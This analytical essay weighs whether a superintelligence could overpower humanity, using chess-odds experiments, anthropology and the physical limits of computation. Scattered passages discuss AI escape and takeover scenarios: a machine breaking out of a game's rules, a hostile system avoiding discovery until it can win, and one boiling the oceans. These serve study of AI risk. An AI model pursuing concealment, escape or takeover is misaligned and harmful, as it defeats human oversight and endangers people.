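When people can't predict what a machine will do, the cause is usually that it is more intelligent than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But a machine that is less competent than people overall can also be hard to predict because it searches among options they rarely consider. Being surprised by a machine is therefore weak evidence that it is smarter than we are.

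Uncontainability also depends on the domain. A beginner can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is containable because people can play perfectly too and hold it to a draw. Yudkowsky adds that this limit holds only if the player is restricted to moves on the grid. A machine could escape it without playing better tic-tac-toe if it turned its own circuits into a radio transmitter, got onto the internet and paid a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

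### Surprises within physics

An air conditioner compresses a vapour, which makes it hot, and lets it give off heat outdoors. The fluid then expands, becomes cold and takes up heat from the room. Nothing here violates a law that held in the eleventh century. In fact the second law of thermodynamics limits the machine just as it limits the heat pump described earlier. With the room at 24 °C and the air outside at 35 °C, or 297 and 308 on the absolute scale, the most heat that any device can remove per unit of electricity is

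297 / (308 − 297) = 27

An eleventh-century scholar who somehow knew the second law could have stated this limit without any idea of how the machine worked.

Everything humans have done that would baffle an ape also obeys physical laws. A helicopter stays up by pushing air down, and it obeys the conservation of momentum as strictly as a falling branch does. The comparison therefore supports step 3, that a superintelligence would find methods nobody has foreseen, but not step 4, because in none of its cases did an agent break a physical law.

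People also differ from apes in having theories that cover devices they have never seen. Carnot's proof, for example, applies to every heat engine, including those nobody has invented. Similarly, a beginner playing against a chess program can't predict its next move but knows that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one. Somebody could object that our laws may be as mistaken as an ape's expectations. That is a reason to examine how well experiments have tested the laws, and the comparison with apes provides no evidence about that.

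For the same reason, a list of the methods humans have thought of is a poor guide to the limits of what a superintelligence could do. If engineers have blocked every known way to break into a power station's computers, they have shown only that an intruder would need to find an unknown one.

### What the 10,000-fold estimate measures

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate the difference in speed, which is one part of the gap. Transistors switch about ten million times as fast as neurons fire, but allowing a thousand steps for each neural spike reduces the advantage to a factor of 10,000.

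*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the thousand steps with a thought experiment. The book starts with a crude model in which every neuron is either firing or not, and hard-wired circuits work out which neurons will fire next. This device would run at transistor speed, but it probably couldn't do a brain's work, because real spikes vary in strength and fade at different rates. It also couldn't learn, since its rules would be fixed in the wiring. The book therefore supposes that hundreds of transistors record the strength of each spike, and that they have to change state a thousand times in a row because 999 interactions alter the spike along its path. The book treats this as a generous allowance, and even with it, a year of human-style thought would take about 53 minutes.

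If the computation that the estimate leaves out, which decides whether a neuron fires at all, takes another *d* steps in sequence, the advantage becomes

10⁷ / (1,000 + *d*)

With *d* = 1,000 the machine is still 5,000 times faster, and with *d* = 100,000 about 100 times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if *d* had to be well over a thousand, because biological computation tends to run in parallel rather than in long sequences. The machine would keep some advantage unless *d* were close to ten million.

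The number measures the delay in a single chain of thought, not how many transistors or how much energy such a mind would need. It also compares speed alone, with the quality of thought held constant. The writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. If the answer is no, speed alone can't explain the difference between humans and apes. Faster thought also doesn't shorten the time experiments take.

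### The objection from culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their power mainly to knowledge that groups build up over generations, and much less to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia in 1861 and ran out of food on the way back. The Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later made their own, but they didn't know all the steps that make the plant safe. They grew weaker despite eating plenty of it, probably because it contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha.

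Henrich also cites experiments in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, and far better at learning from a demonstration. If he is right, step 2 of the ape argument compares the wrong things. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years and farmed for only the last 12,000, so for 96% of that time they did little that would have astonished a chimpanzee.

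In 2004 Henrich published a simple model of how knowledge accumulates. Each learner copies the most skilled of *N* people. The copy usually falls short by an amount α, but copies vary with a spread β, and a few turn out better than the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

If α is nine times β, a population needs about e^(9 − 0.577) ≈ 4,500 people to avoid losing the skill. Henrich used the model to explain why the Tasmanians, perhaps 4,000 people cut off by rising seas, seem to have lost some of their tools. Archaeologists dispute this history.

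The model gives little reason to expect that culture will hold machines back. A program can copy another's knowledge exactly, which makes the loss α zero. Exact copying also removes the lucky variations, but copies with different experiences would supply new ones. A system trained on human writing also starts with a large part of human culture.

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples and surpassed a champion program after playing 44 million games against itself (Joshi, 2025, *Search-contempt*). But it had a perfect simulation of chess, and nobody has a perfect simulation of how a fern affects the human body. Where knowledge exists only in people's practice, as the preparation of nardoo did, a newcomer has to learn it from them or discover it by trial and error. Culture is therefore a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone would bring immediate power, but a weaker reason to expect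 a low limit on the power it could eventually bring.

### Are humans already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch denies step 2. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He bases this idea on computers. A computer with a small set of basic operations can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Adding operations makes it faster but doesn't extend what it can compute. Deutsch thinks human thought became universal in a similar way, while the thought of apes never did. If he is right, a machine could think faster or remember more than people, but it couldn't have ideas that people could never understand. People can also use computers to add to their own speed and memory.

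If Deutsch is right, the gap between humans and a superintelligence would be unlike the gap between apes and humans. The theory of computation supports his argument, but nobody has proved that understanding works like computing. A person can follow any program by hand without understanding why it works.

Even if people are universal, "in principle" covers a great deal of time. Suppose a chess program does ten billion arithmetical operations to choose a move. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need

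10¹⁰ / (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 years

to choose the same move, and would have lost on time long before. Using a second computer would help, but then the person would be relying on a machine as well. An eleventh-century builder could have learnt how an air conditioner works from a patient teacher. This wouldn't have helped the builder foresee one.

Deutsch likewise argues that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, since predicting it would mean already having it. He also thinks that anything the laws of nature permit is achievable with the right knowledge. On his view, a superintelligence could therefore use methods nobody foresaw, and the laws of physics would be the only ultimate limit on what it could achieve.

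### Many scales, and mosquitoes

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects that intelligence is not a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which most people couldn't do, so he argues that it makes little sense to rank squirrels, people and machines on a single scale.

A small calculation supports Kelly's point that intelligence has no single scale. Suppose minds differ in ten unrelated abilities, and pick two minds at random. The chance that one of them is better at all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 500, so for most pairs we couldn't say which is smarter. But the definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale, because a system can still be better at nearly all cognitive tasks. Engineers who want such a system also don't pick minds at random, and they can combine systems that are good at different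 things. Kelly's point is a stronger objection to the ape comparison, which suggests that we can infer the size of the gap to a third kind of mind from the gap between two species.

People also point out that humans are much smarter than mosquitoes and viruses and still don't control them. Malaria, which mosquitoes spread, kills about 600,000 people a year. This is good evidence that a huge lead in intelligence doesn't guarantee control, but mosquitoes have protections that people lack. Suppose a spraying campaign kills 99% of the mosquitoes in a valley, and the survivors multiply tenfold in each generation. Two generations later, after a month or so, the valley is full again. A human population that lost 99% of its members and grew at 2% a year, close to the fastest our species has managed, would need

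ln 100 / ln 1.02 ≈ 233 years

to recover. Humans breed slowly, so in a conflict with a smarter agent they would be more like rhinoceroses than mosquitoes.

People also avoid methods that would kill mosquitoes but poison everything else. An agent that didn't care about side effects would have more options. Some of the successes used methods that no mosquito or virus could have anticipated. Vaccination had ended the natural spread of smallpox by 1977. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported a genetic change that spreads through inheritance and wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within eleven generations.

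### Chess at odds

Chess players have a way to measure how far skill can make up for a shortage of resources, which these comparisons don't measure. A much stronger player can give odds, which means starting with some pieces missing.

Chess ratings predict results. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, reported games against the program Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549. He put his own rating at around 1,100, which gives him roughly one chance in 1.3 million in an equal game. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it won about half. Without a rook, it beat him in almost every game, and he needed about fifty games to win one.

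The AI-safety educator Robert Miles compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that a large enough shortage of resources will defeat any level of intelligence. When he played with that advantage, he avoided gross blunders and swapped pieces whenever he could. On the usual scale of piece values, he began with 39 points against 30. Trading off all the bishops and knights leaves 27 against 18, which raises his lead from 30% to 50% and leaves his opponent fewer pieces to set traps with.

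Stockfish, however, looks for moves that are best against a perfect opponent. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against perfect play, so its search does little to favor moves that would confuse a person. Volunteers have since built versions of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero for giving odds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes and hosts these versions, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the volunteers train its neural networks on games against other networks that imitate human play.

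Joshi's search method added more strength. A standard search looks ahead by trying moves for both sides, and it returns more often to those that turn out well. Suppose the opponent has a tempting capture that loses and a quiet move that wins. After 40 visits, the search may have tried the capture 30 times and the quiet move 10 times. With more visits, it tries the quiet move almost every time, so setting the trap looks pointless. Joshi's version freezes the probabilities of the opponent's moves after a set number of visits. If it froze them at 40, it would keep the capture's probability at 30/40, or 75%, while still searching its own moves in depth.

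Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins, standard search | Wins, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more computation made the standard program worse at this task because it got better at calculating why its own traps should fail. The new method gained about 150 rating points against people online because it had a better model of a fallible opponent.

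Before 2023, Joshi notes, even the best programs couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2,000 when giving odds. By late 2025, a person needed to be close to international master strength, about 2,400, to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). An amateur with an extra queen would now usually lose. titotal's result applied to Stockfish and didn't establish the limit of skill at queen odds.

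Some of the strongest players have tried the bots. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's three matches. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) quotes Kaufman's account of four games against Jaan Ehlvest, once fifth in the world. Jeffery Xiong's result comes from *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026), in a contest where he gave up a knight in return for Leela's queen.

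| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each human player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (usually about a minute) | Drawn match |
| Queen | Ehlvest | 3 minutes | Leela won 3–1 |
| Queen for a knight | Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9½–4½ |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Leela won 14–2 |
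| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

Four games against Ehlvest are too few to prove much. Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in a contest where masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed, though he had a losing record on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

Leela does much of this by avoiding the trades that titotal looked for, since, as Kaufman explains, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90%.

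More time to think helps people a great deal. Kaufman, who is 78, generally loses at queen odds in blitz and wins at slower speeds. Leela Chess Zero compares the Jerusalem games with blitz games by leading grandmasters and estimates that the longer time improved human play by about 600 points. The slow games give a player 6,600 seconds for 40 moves, about 25 times the 260 seconds in the blitz games. By the rating formula, a 600-point lead gives an expected score of 97%, so a mind that thought 25 times faster than an equally good opponent would win nearly every point. The estimate is rough because the Jerusalem players were mostly young and probably better than their ratings, which would make the true improvement smaller. It also can't be extrapolated to a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster.

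Online results probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying. People may also copy Leela's fast play and make more mistakes. If the handicap is large enough, Leela's skill no longer makes up for the missing pieces. One reader, who had played about fifteen ordinary games of chess in his life, needed about nine attempts to beat Leela when it played without its bishops and knights. Once few pieces remained, he could check each of Leela's possible moves for danger.

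This fits titotal's claim that some disadvantage is always too great, but it doesn't show where that point is outside chess. In chess, both players see the whole board, and neither can invent a new piece or persuade the other side's pieces to defect. titotal acknowledges that secrets, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side in the real world. He also notes that the imbalance could be far larger than a queen, especially if people discovered a hostile system early, while it still depended on them for electricity. A commenter replied that such a system would avoid discovery until it could win. Clancy, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that chess may leave too little room for radically new ideas, and that a game with more possible strategies, such as Go, might show more of what a superior mind can do.

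A chess engine can practise more freely than a system trying to overpower humanity could, and this difference favours people. Leela's odds networks each learned from 100,000 to 500,000 training games, and losing a game had no consequences for them. Such a system couldn't fail that often in the real world. It would have to practise in simulations or learn from records of human behaviour, and the skill it gained would depend on how closely these matched the real contest.

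## How much computation known physics allows

A system that practises in simulations, or thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, needs a lot of computation. Known physics limits how much computation a machine can do with a given amount of energy, matter, space and time. Ordinary chips are much closer to some of these limits than to others. The speed of light already affects their design, while the quantum limit on speed is more than 10^30 times their current speed.

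### The heat from erasing a bit

A computer erases a bit when it sets a memory cell to 0 whether the cell held 0 or 1, so two different starting states of the cell end up the same. Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) explains why this usually produces heat, an effect Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. The laws that govern molecules never merge two states into one. The difference between the cell's two possible starting states must therefore persist outside the cell, usually as heat in the random motion of nearby molecules.

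A simple model gives the amount. Suppose a single molecule in a box represents the bit, with the left half meaning 0 and the right half 1. To erase the bit, take out the partition between the halves and push the molecule into the left half with a piston. One molecule at temperature *T* in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the work needed to halve the volume is

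*kT* ln(*V* / ½*V*) = *kT* ln 2

The molecule is no hotter at the end, so all this work has left the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and his colleagues tested this with a tiny glass bead that a laser held in one of two positions. The slower they erased the bead's position, the closer the heat came to Landauer's figure. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton object that the principle adds nothing to the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett agrees that it is in a sense a restatement of that law, but this makes it as secure as the law.

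Erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder computer. At 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, the minimum is a hundredth of that at room temperature. On Earth this saves no energy overall, because the heat has to be pumped out into warmer surroundings. Moving one joule from 3 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least (300 − 3)/3 = 99 joules of work, which brings the total to at least the energy needed to erase the bit at room temperature.

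### What 20 watts and 946 megawatts allow

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, put the room-temperature limit at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would pay for

20 × 3.5 × 10²⁰ = 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second

Colossus 2, the largest AI data center now operating, has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. For that much power, the same calculation gives about 3 × 10²⁹ erasures a second.

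Actual chips get far less computation from their electricity. Nvidia's 700-watt H100 processor does about 10¹⁵ arithmetical operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 240 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Each operation passes through something like a thousand logic gates, most of which discard a bit or so, and the energy per gate is therefore about 250,000 times Landauer's minimum. *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (Garner and Vedral, 2016) gives a similar figure, placing the computers of the time at least five or six powers of ten from the limit. At Landauer's minimum, the gates in a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could do their present work on about 4 kilowatts, which is less than many electric cookers draw.

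An ordinary chip could not reach Landauer's minimum, because it also has to be reliable. The chance that heat flips a bit is proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy barrier that holds the bit (Sandberg 1999, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*). With a barrier of only *kT* ln 2, that factor is one half, which is far too high for reliable computing. Reducing it to 10⁻²⁰ takes a barrier of 46 *kT*, or about 66 times Landauer's minimum. If the chip loses the barrier energy every time it switches a gate, it could be at most about 4,000 times more efficient than today's hardware, not 250,000 times. A different kind of circuit could recover that energy and avoid this limit.

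### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat. According to Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), this was wrong, because only operations that lose information must release that heat. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be worked out from its output, and in principle it need not release any heat.

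Engineers can build any logic circuit from gates that, like NOT, lose no information. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Because the gate leaves those two unchanged, applying it again returns the third bit to its original value.

A reversible computer fills up with leftover bits, and erasing them would dissipate the energy required by Landauer's principle. Bennett found the solution in 1973. The computer records every step as it runs the calculation, then copies the answer into blank memory. Finally, it runs the calculation backwards, which returns the record to its blank starting state without erasing anything and leaves only the input and the answer.

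So Landauer's principle is a physical limit on erasing but only a conditional limit on computing. Avoiding it has other costs:

- **Time and memory.** The machine does the work forwards and backwards and has to store the record in between. More elaborate versions need only a little more memory than the original calculation.
- **Slowness.** In the designs Bennett describes that work in contact with warm surroundings, the heat from each step falls in proportion to the speed. A circuit running at a tenth of the speed releases a tenth of the heat per step, but it takes ten such circuits to do the same work in the same time.
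- **Errors.** Correcting an error turns several wrong states into one right one, so it is an erasure. Sandberg notes that deep energy barriers make errors rare, and that a reversible machine doesn't lose the barrier energy when it computes.
- **The outside world.** A machine can't run the weather backwards to forget what a sensor told it. Sandberg therefore expects even a reversible computer to spend energy on observing and acting.

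Takahashi and Hayashi show that a machine with an endless supply of blank memory could record information while releasing almost no heat. However, blanking that memory beforehand may have taken energy, and Landauer's limit applies fully once the machine reuses its memory.

Lloyd mentions that electronic circuits with reversible logic have been built and that they released considerably less heat than conventional ones. Bennett gives the copying of DNA into RNA as a natural process that is close to reversible. But no reversible processor competes with a commercial AI chip, and nobody knows how much of the theoretical energy saving a large reversible processor would achieve.

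### How fast a system can change

Landauer's principle concerns the energy a computer turns into heat, but the energy a computer contains also limits how fast it can compute. In quantum mechanics, a system with a definite energy never changes observably. To change, it must be in a combination of states with different energies, each of which oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. A system with little energy can therefore change only slowly.

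Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, turned this into an exact bound. Let *pₙ* be the share of the mixture with energy *Eₙ*, measured from the lowest energy the system can have, and let *E* be the average. After a time *t*, the system is fully distinguishable from its starting state only if two sums are both zero:

Σ *pₙ* cos(2π*Eₙt*/*h*) = 0 and Σ *pₙ* sin(2π*Eₙt*/*h*) = 0

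where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For any *x* that isn't negative, cos *x* is at least 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Putting this into the first sum and using the second to remove the sines leaves

0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*

so *t* is at least *h*/4*E*. A system can thus make at most 4*E*/*h* complete changes a second, or 6 × 10³³ for each joule. That rate is possible only for switching back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long series of different states manages half of it, about 3 × 10³³ per joule. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't change the total.

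Machines can reach this bound for the energy they actually use. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) argues that quantum computers can do so if *E* counts only the energy of the interactions that operate the gates. Biological information processing is much slower than the bound allows, except for some steps in photosynthesis.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He converted a computer's whole mass into energy with *E* = *mc*² and divided by Planck's constant, which gives

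*c*²/*h* ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram

His number is a quarter of Margolus and Levitin's bound, but his reasoning was weaker. He relied on the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and was criticized for misreading it, according to Lloyd. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) calls the validity of his treatment largely disputed. Sandberg quotes Landauer's complaint that people derive such limits on a napkin over lunch and then publish them.

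Even the sound version has a gap, because the theorem limits only how fast a system can pass through fully distinguishable states. Most writers had assumed that every step of a computation needs a new one. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum computer whose steps don't need one. Its clock, a set of quantum bits, records how many steps are complete. The clock starts in a broad superposition of many readings, so a single step barely changes the overall state. However long the calculation, the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states and finishes in roughly the minimum time needed to flip a single bit with the same energy.

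The theorem therefore sets a physical limit on how fast a system can completely change state, but it limits computation only conditionally. Jordan's machine gets more steps from its energy, but its speed can grow without limit only if its parts interact ever more strongly. He doesn't conclude that computers could be infinitely fast, and he leaves open whether his machine could cope with noise. He thinks a firm limit would need further assumptions, such as a maximum density of quantum bits and a maximum speed for signals.

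### Space and delay

A region of limited size and energy can be in only a limited number of distinguishable states, so it can hold only a limited number of bits. Jacob Bekenstein's bound for a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* is

*I* ≤ 2π*ER* / (ħ*c* ln 2)

where ħ is *h*/2π. Written in terms of mass, this is 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram and metre. One kilogram in a sphere of one litre, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, could hold at most

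2.6 × 10⁴³ × 1 × 0.062 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁴² bits

Using the same formula, Sandberg calculates that a hydrogen atom could store at most four million bits. Nobody knows how to store anything close to that much in an atom. Only black holes reach the bound, and Sandberg thinks it is far above what ordinary physics suggests real memories could hold.

The speed of light is a much more practical constraint. Light travels only 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip, and electrical signals on a chip are slower. Sandberg divides the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time one of its parts takes to act. The ratio is about 1 for a human brain, where signals travel a tenth of a metre at 100 metres a second and neurons take about a thousandth of a second to act. He estimates a ratio of about 3 for the whole internet, so its delays, relative to the speed of its parts, are not much worse than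 a brain's.

The faster a mind runs, the smaller it has to be for all of it to act together. A person's brain acts as a whole over about a tenth of a second. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg takes that distance as the maximum size of a human-like mind running at normal speed. At 10,000 times that speed, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares calculate from transistors, the limit is 3 kilometres. A large data centre fits within that, but a network spread over several continents doesn't. Distant parts could still work on separate problems. As in a human brain, local parts could react quickly while slower processes coordinate them.

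### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd asked what all these bounds would allow a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". If its entire mass became energy available for computing, it would have *mc*² ≈ 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The maximum rate is then

4 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second

To estimate the memory, Lloyd treated the contents of the litre as light in equilibrium and counted the states it could be in, which gave a capacity of about 2 × 10³¹ bits at a temperature of 590 million kelvin. He compared the memory at that temperature to a thermonuclear explosion or a small piece of the Big Bang.

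No container could hold the light inside the laptop. Light in equilibrium exerts a pressure equal to one third of its energy per unit of volume, so the pressure here would be 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals. Sandberg estimates that the bonds in diamond break at about 1.6 × 10¹¹ pascals, so the laptop's case would have to be nearly 200 million times stronger than diamond. Science News' *Going to digital extremes* describes the design as a computer that converts its mass to energy during "its first and only run".

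Errors would be just as serious a problem, because the machine would have to radiate unwanted bits through its surface. Lloyd calculated that it could keep up only if fewer than one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong. Even then it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the total output of the Sun, and would replace its whole mass-energy in less than a billionth of a second. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

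Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would make its computation less parallel but no more practical. The black hole would store only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Whether anyone could read an answer from its radiation is unknown, because there is no established theory of quantum gravity.

Lloyd also considered a gentler design, in which each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter stores one bit. That gives about 10²⁵ bits. Ordinary electrical forces could flip each of them about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations. This sounds more realistic, but heat still rules out most ways of doing it. If every operation erased a bit at 300 kelvin, the machine would release

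10⁴⁰ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ watts

or more than a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To get by with one kilowatt of cooling, it could erase a bit, or correct an error, only once in about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. Getting data in and out would be slow as well. At a trillion bits a second, reading even a hundredth of its memory one bit at a time would take more than 3,000 years.

The calculation is best read as a proof that some amounts of computation are unreachable. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same bounds to the whole universe and finds that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. Even a superintelligence could not carry out a plan that needs 10¹³⁰ operations.

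### Is the brain close to a practical limit?

The physical limits on what the universe could compute are far above what present chips can do, but some people argue that anything an engineer could build faces much lower limits. One version of the argument starts from the brain. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky estimated that a single operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, produces 15,000 attojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules) of heat. This is about five million times Landauer's minimum, which he took as a sign that the brain is far from the best possible computer.

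The programmer Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, that Yudkowsky had compared the wrong things, because a synapse does much more than erase one bit. It multiplies a signal by an adjustable strength, and the result has to reach other neurons some distance away. Cannell concludes that once those jobs are included, the brain is close to the best that any conventional, irreversible computer could do with the same power.

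The multiplication shows how quickly the gap can shrink. Suppose a synapse represents a quantity by the number of particles that cross it. With *N* particles, the random variation is about √*N*, so getting the quantity right to one part in 100 takes about 100² = 10,000 particles. If moving each one reliably takes 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly the energy of a chemical bond, the operation needs 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Yudkowsky's figure is then only 15 times the minimum. But that minimum depends on the method. A digital circuit can hold a number to one part in 128 with seven bits, and the energy this takes grows with the number of digits, not with the square of the precision.

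Yudkowsky replied in 2023 that a single spike moves thousands of ions and signalling molecules irreversibly, and that nothing so wasteful could be within a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limit. He and Cannell may both be right, because they were discussing different limits. Yudkowsky meant the limit for any system that thinks at that temperature, while Cannell meant the limit for devices that work roughly as brains and present chips do.

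Their dispute also involves wires. Cannell argues that moving a bit along a wire takes a minimum amount of energy per nanometre, and that existing chips are not far from that minimum. The physicist Steven Byrnes disputed this in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). The physics of charging a wire supports Byrnes. A one-millimetre wire on a chip has a capacitance *C* of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ farads, and sending a pulse along it at a voltage *V* takes about *CV*² of energy. At 0.7 volts this is 10⁻¹³ joules. At 7 millivolts it is ten thousand times less, and the signal is still about fifty times stronger than the wire's thermal noise, which is √(*kT*/*C*) ≈ 0.14 millivolts. Today's transistors prevent chips from using such low voltages, because at room temperature they need at least 60 millivolts to change their current tenfold. The minimum energy per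 nanometre therefore depends on the switches at the ends of the wire.

Even if Cannell is right, a limit on efficiency doesn't restrict how large a system can be. Colossus 2 has as much power as 47 million brains use, so machines that only matched the brain's efficiency could run 47 million brains' worth of computation in that one building, though their ability might not increase in proportion.

### Dettmers's argument from chips

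Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for making AI models run on less hardware, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do roughly any mental work people can. Dettmers complains that people who discuss AGI treat computation as abstract and forget that it happens in physical devices.

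His central point is that useful computation has to bring distant information together, which takes more time and energy as the distance grows. Memory close to the processor is fast but small, and larger memory has to be further away. Energy figures for AI processors support him. Fetching a bit from the separate memory chips beside the processor takes about 4 × 10⁻¹² joules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, about 90 times the energy of one operation on it. A chip therefore spends most of its energy fetching data unless it uses each number many times after fetching it.

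Dettmers also argues that processors stopped improving much for their cost around 2018, and that the gains since then came from features engineers can add only once. For example, shortening numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 roughly doubled the speed each time, but a number must have at least one bit, so at most two more halvings remain. He expected the remaining improvements, including better ways to connect processors into large systems, to run out within a year or two.

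Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered him the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He argued that AI developers were far from making full use of the hardware they already had. Training runs often reached only about a fifth of a chip's theoretical speed, which leaves room for up to a fivefold gain without new chips. The models then available had also been trained on older, smaller clusters of processors, so their abilities were weak evidence of what the newest clusters could produce.

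Dettmers is right that computation uses physical resources and that the length of numbers can be halved only so many times. But his argument is mostly about engineering limits, meaning what it would take to improve today's type of chip over the next few years. The energy needed to fetch a number depends on how far away engineers put the memory, and they can stack it on top of the processor or do some of the arithmetic inside it. None of his points shows that the remaining 250,000-fold reduction to Landauer's minimum is impossible, though they are good reasons not to expect it soon.

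### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, predict that if computation keeps growing exponentially, this heat will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. They distinguish fossil and nuclear fuels, which add heat to the Earth by releasing stored energy, from solar panels and wind turbines, which mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

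They don't say how much heat the planet could take, but a rough figure is easy to find. When the Earth warms by one degree, it sends about 1.2 more watts into space from each square metre. Its surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the added heat that would eventually raise its temperature by one degree is

1.2 × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ watts

This is about 30 times humanity's current total power use and more than 600,000 times that of Colossus 2. It would power 30 trillion human brains at 20 watts each, or nearly 4,000 for every person alive.

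The limit is therefore distant, but exponential growth could reach it quickly. The International Energy Agency put the electricity use of the world's data centres in 2024 at 415 terawatt-hours, an average of about 5 × 10¹⁰ watts. If that doubled every year, it would reach 6 × 10¹⁴ watts after about fourteen years. That is some thirty times the world's present energy supply, so energy is likely to limit growth before heat does. One degree of warming would also do harm without making further growth impossible. A system indifferent to people could keep growing past it, as the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's story does when it boils the oceans.

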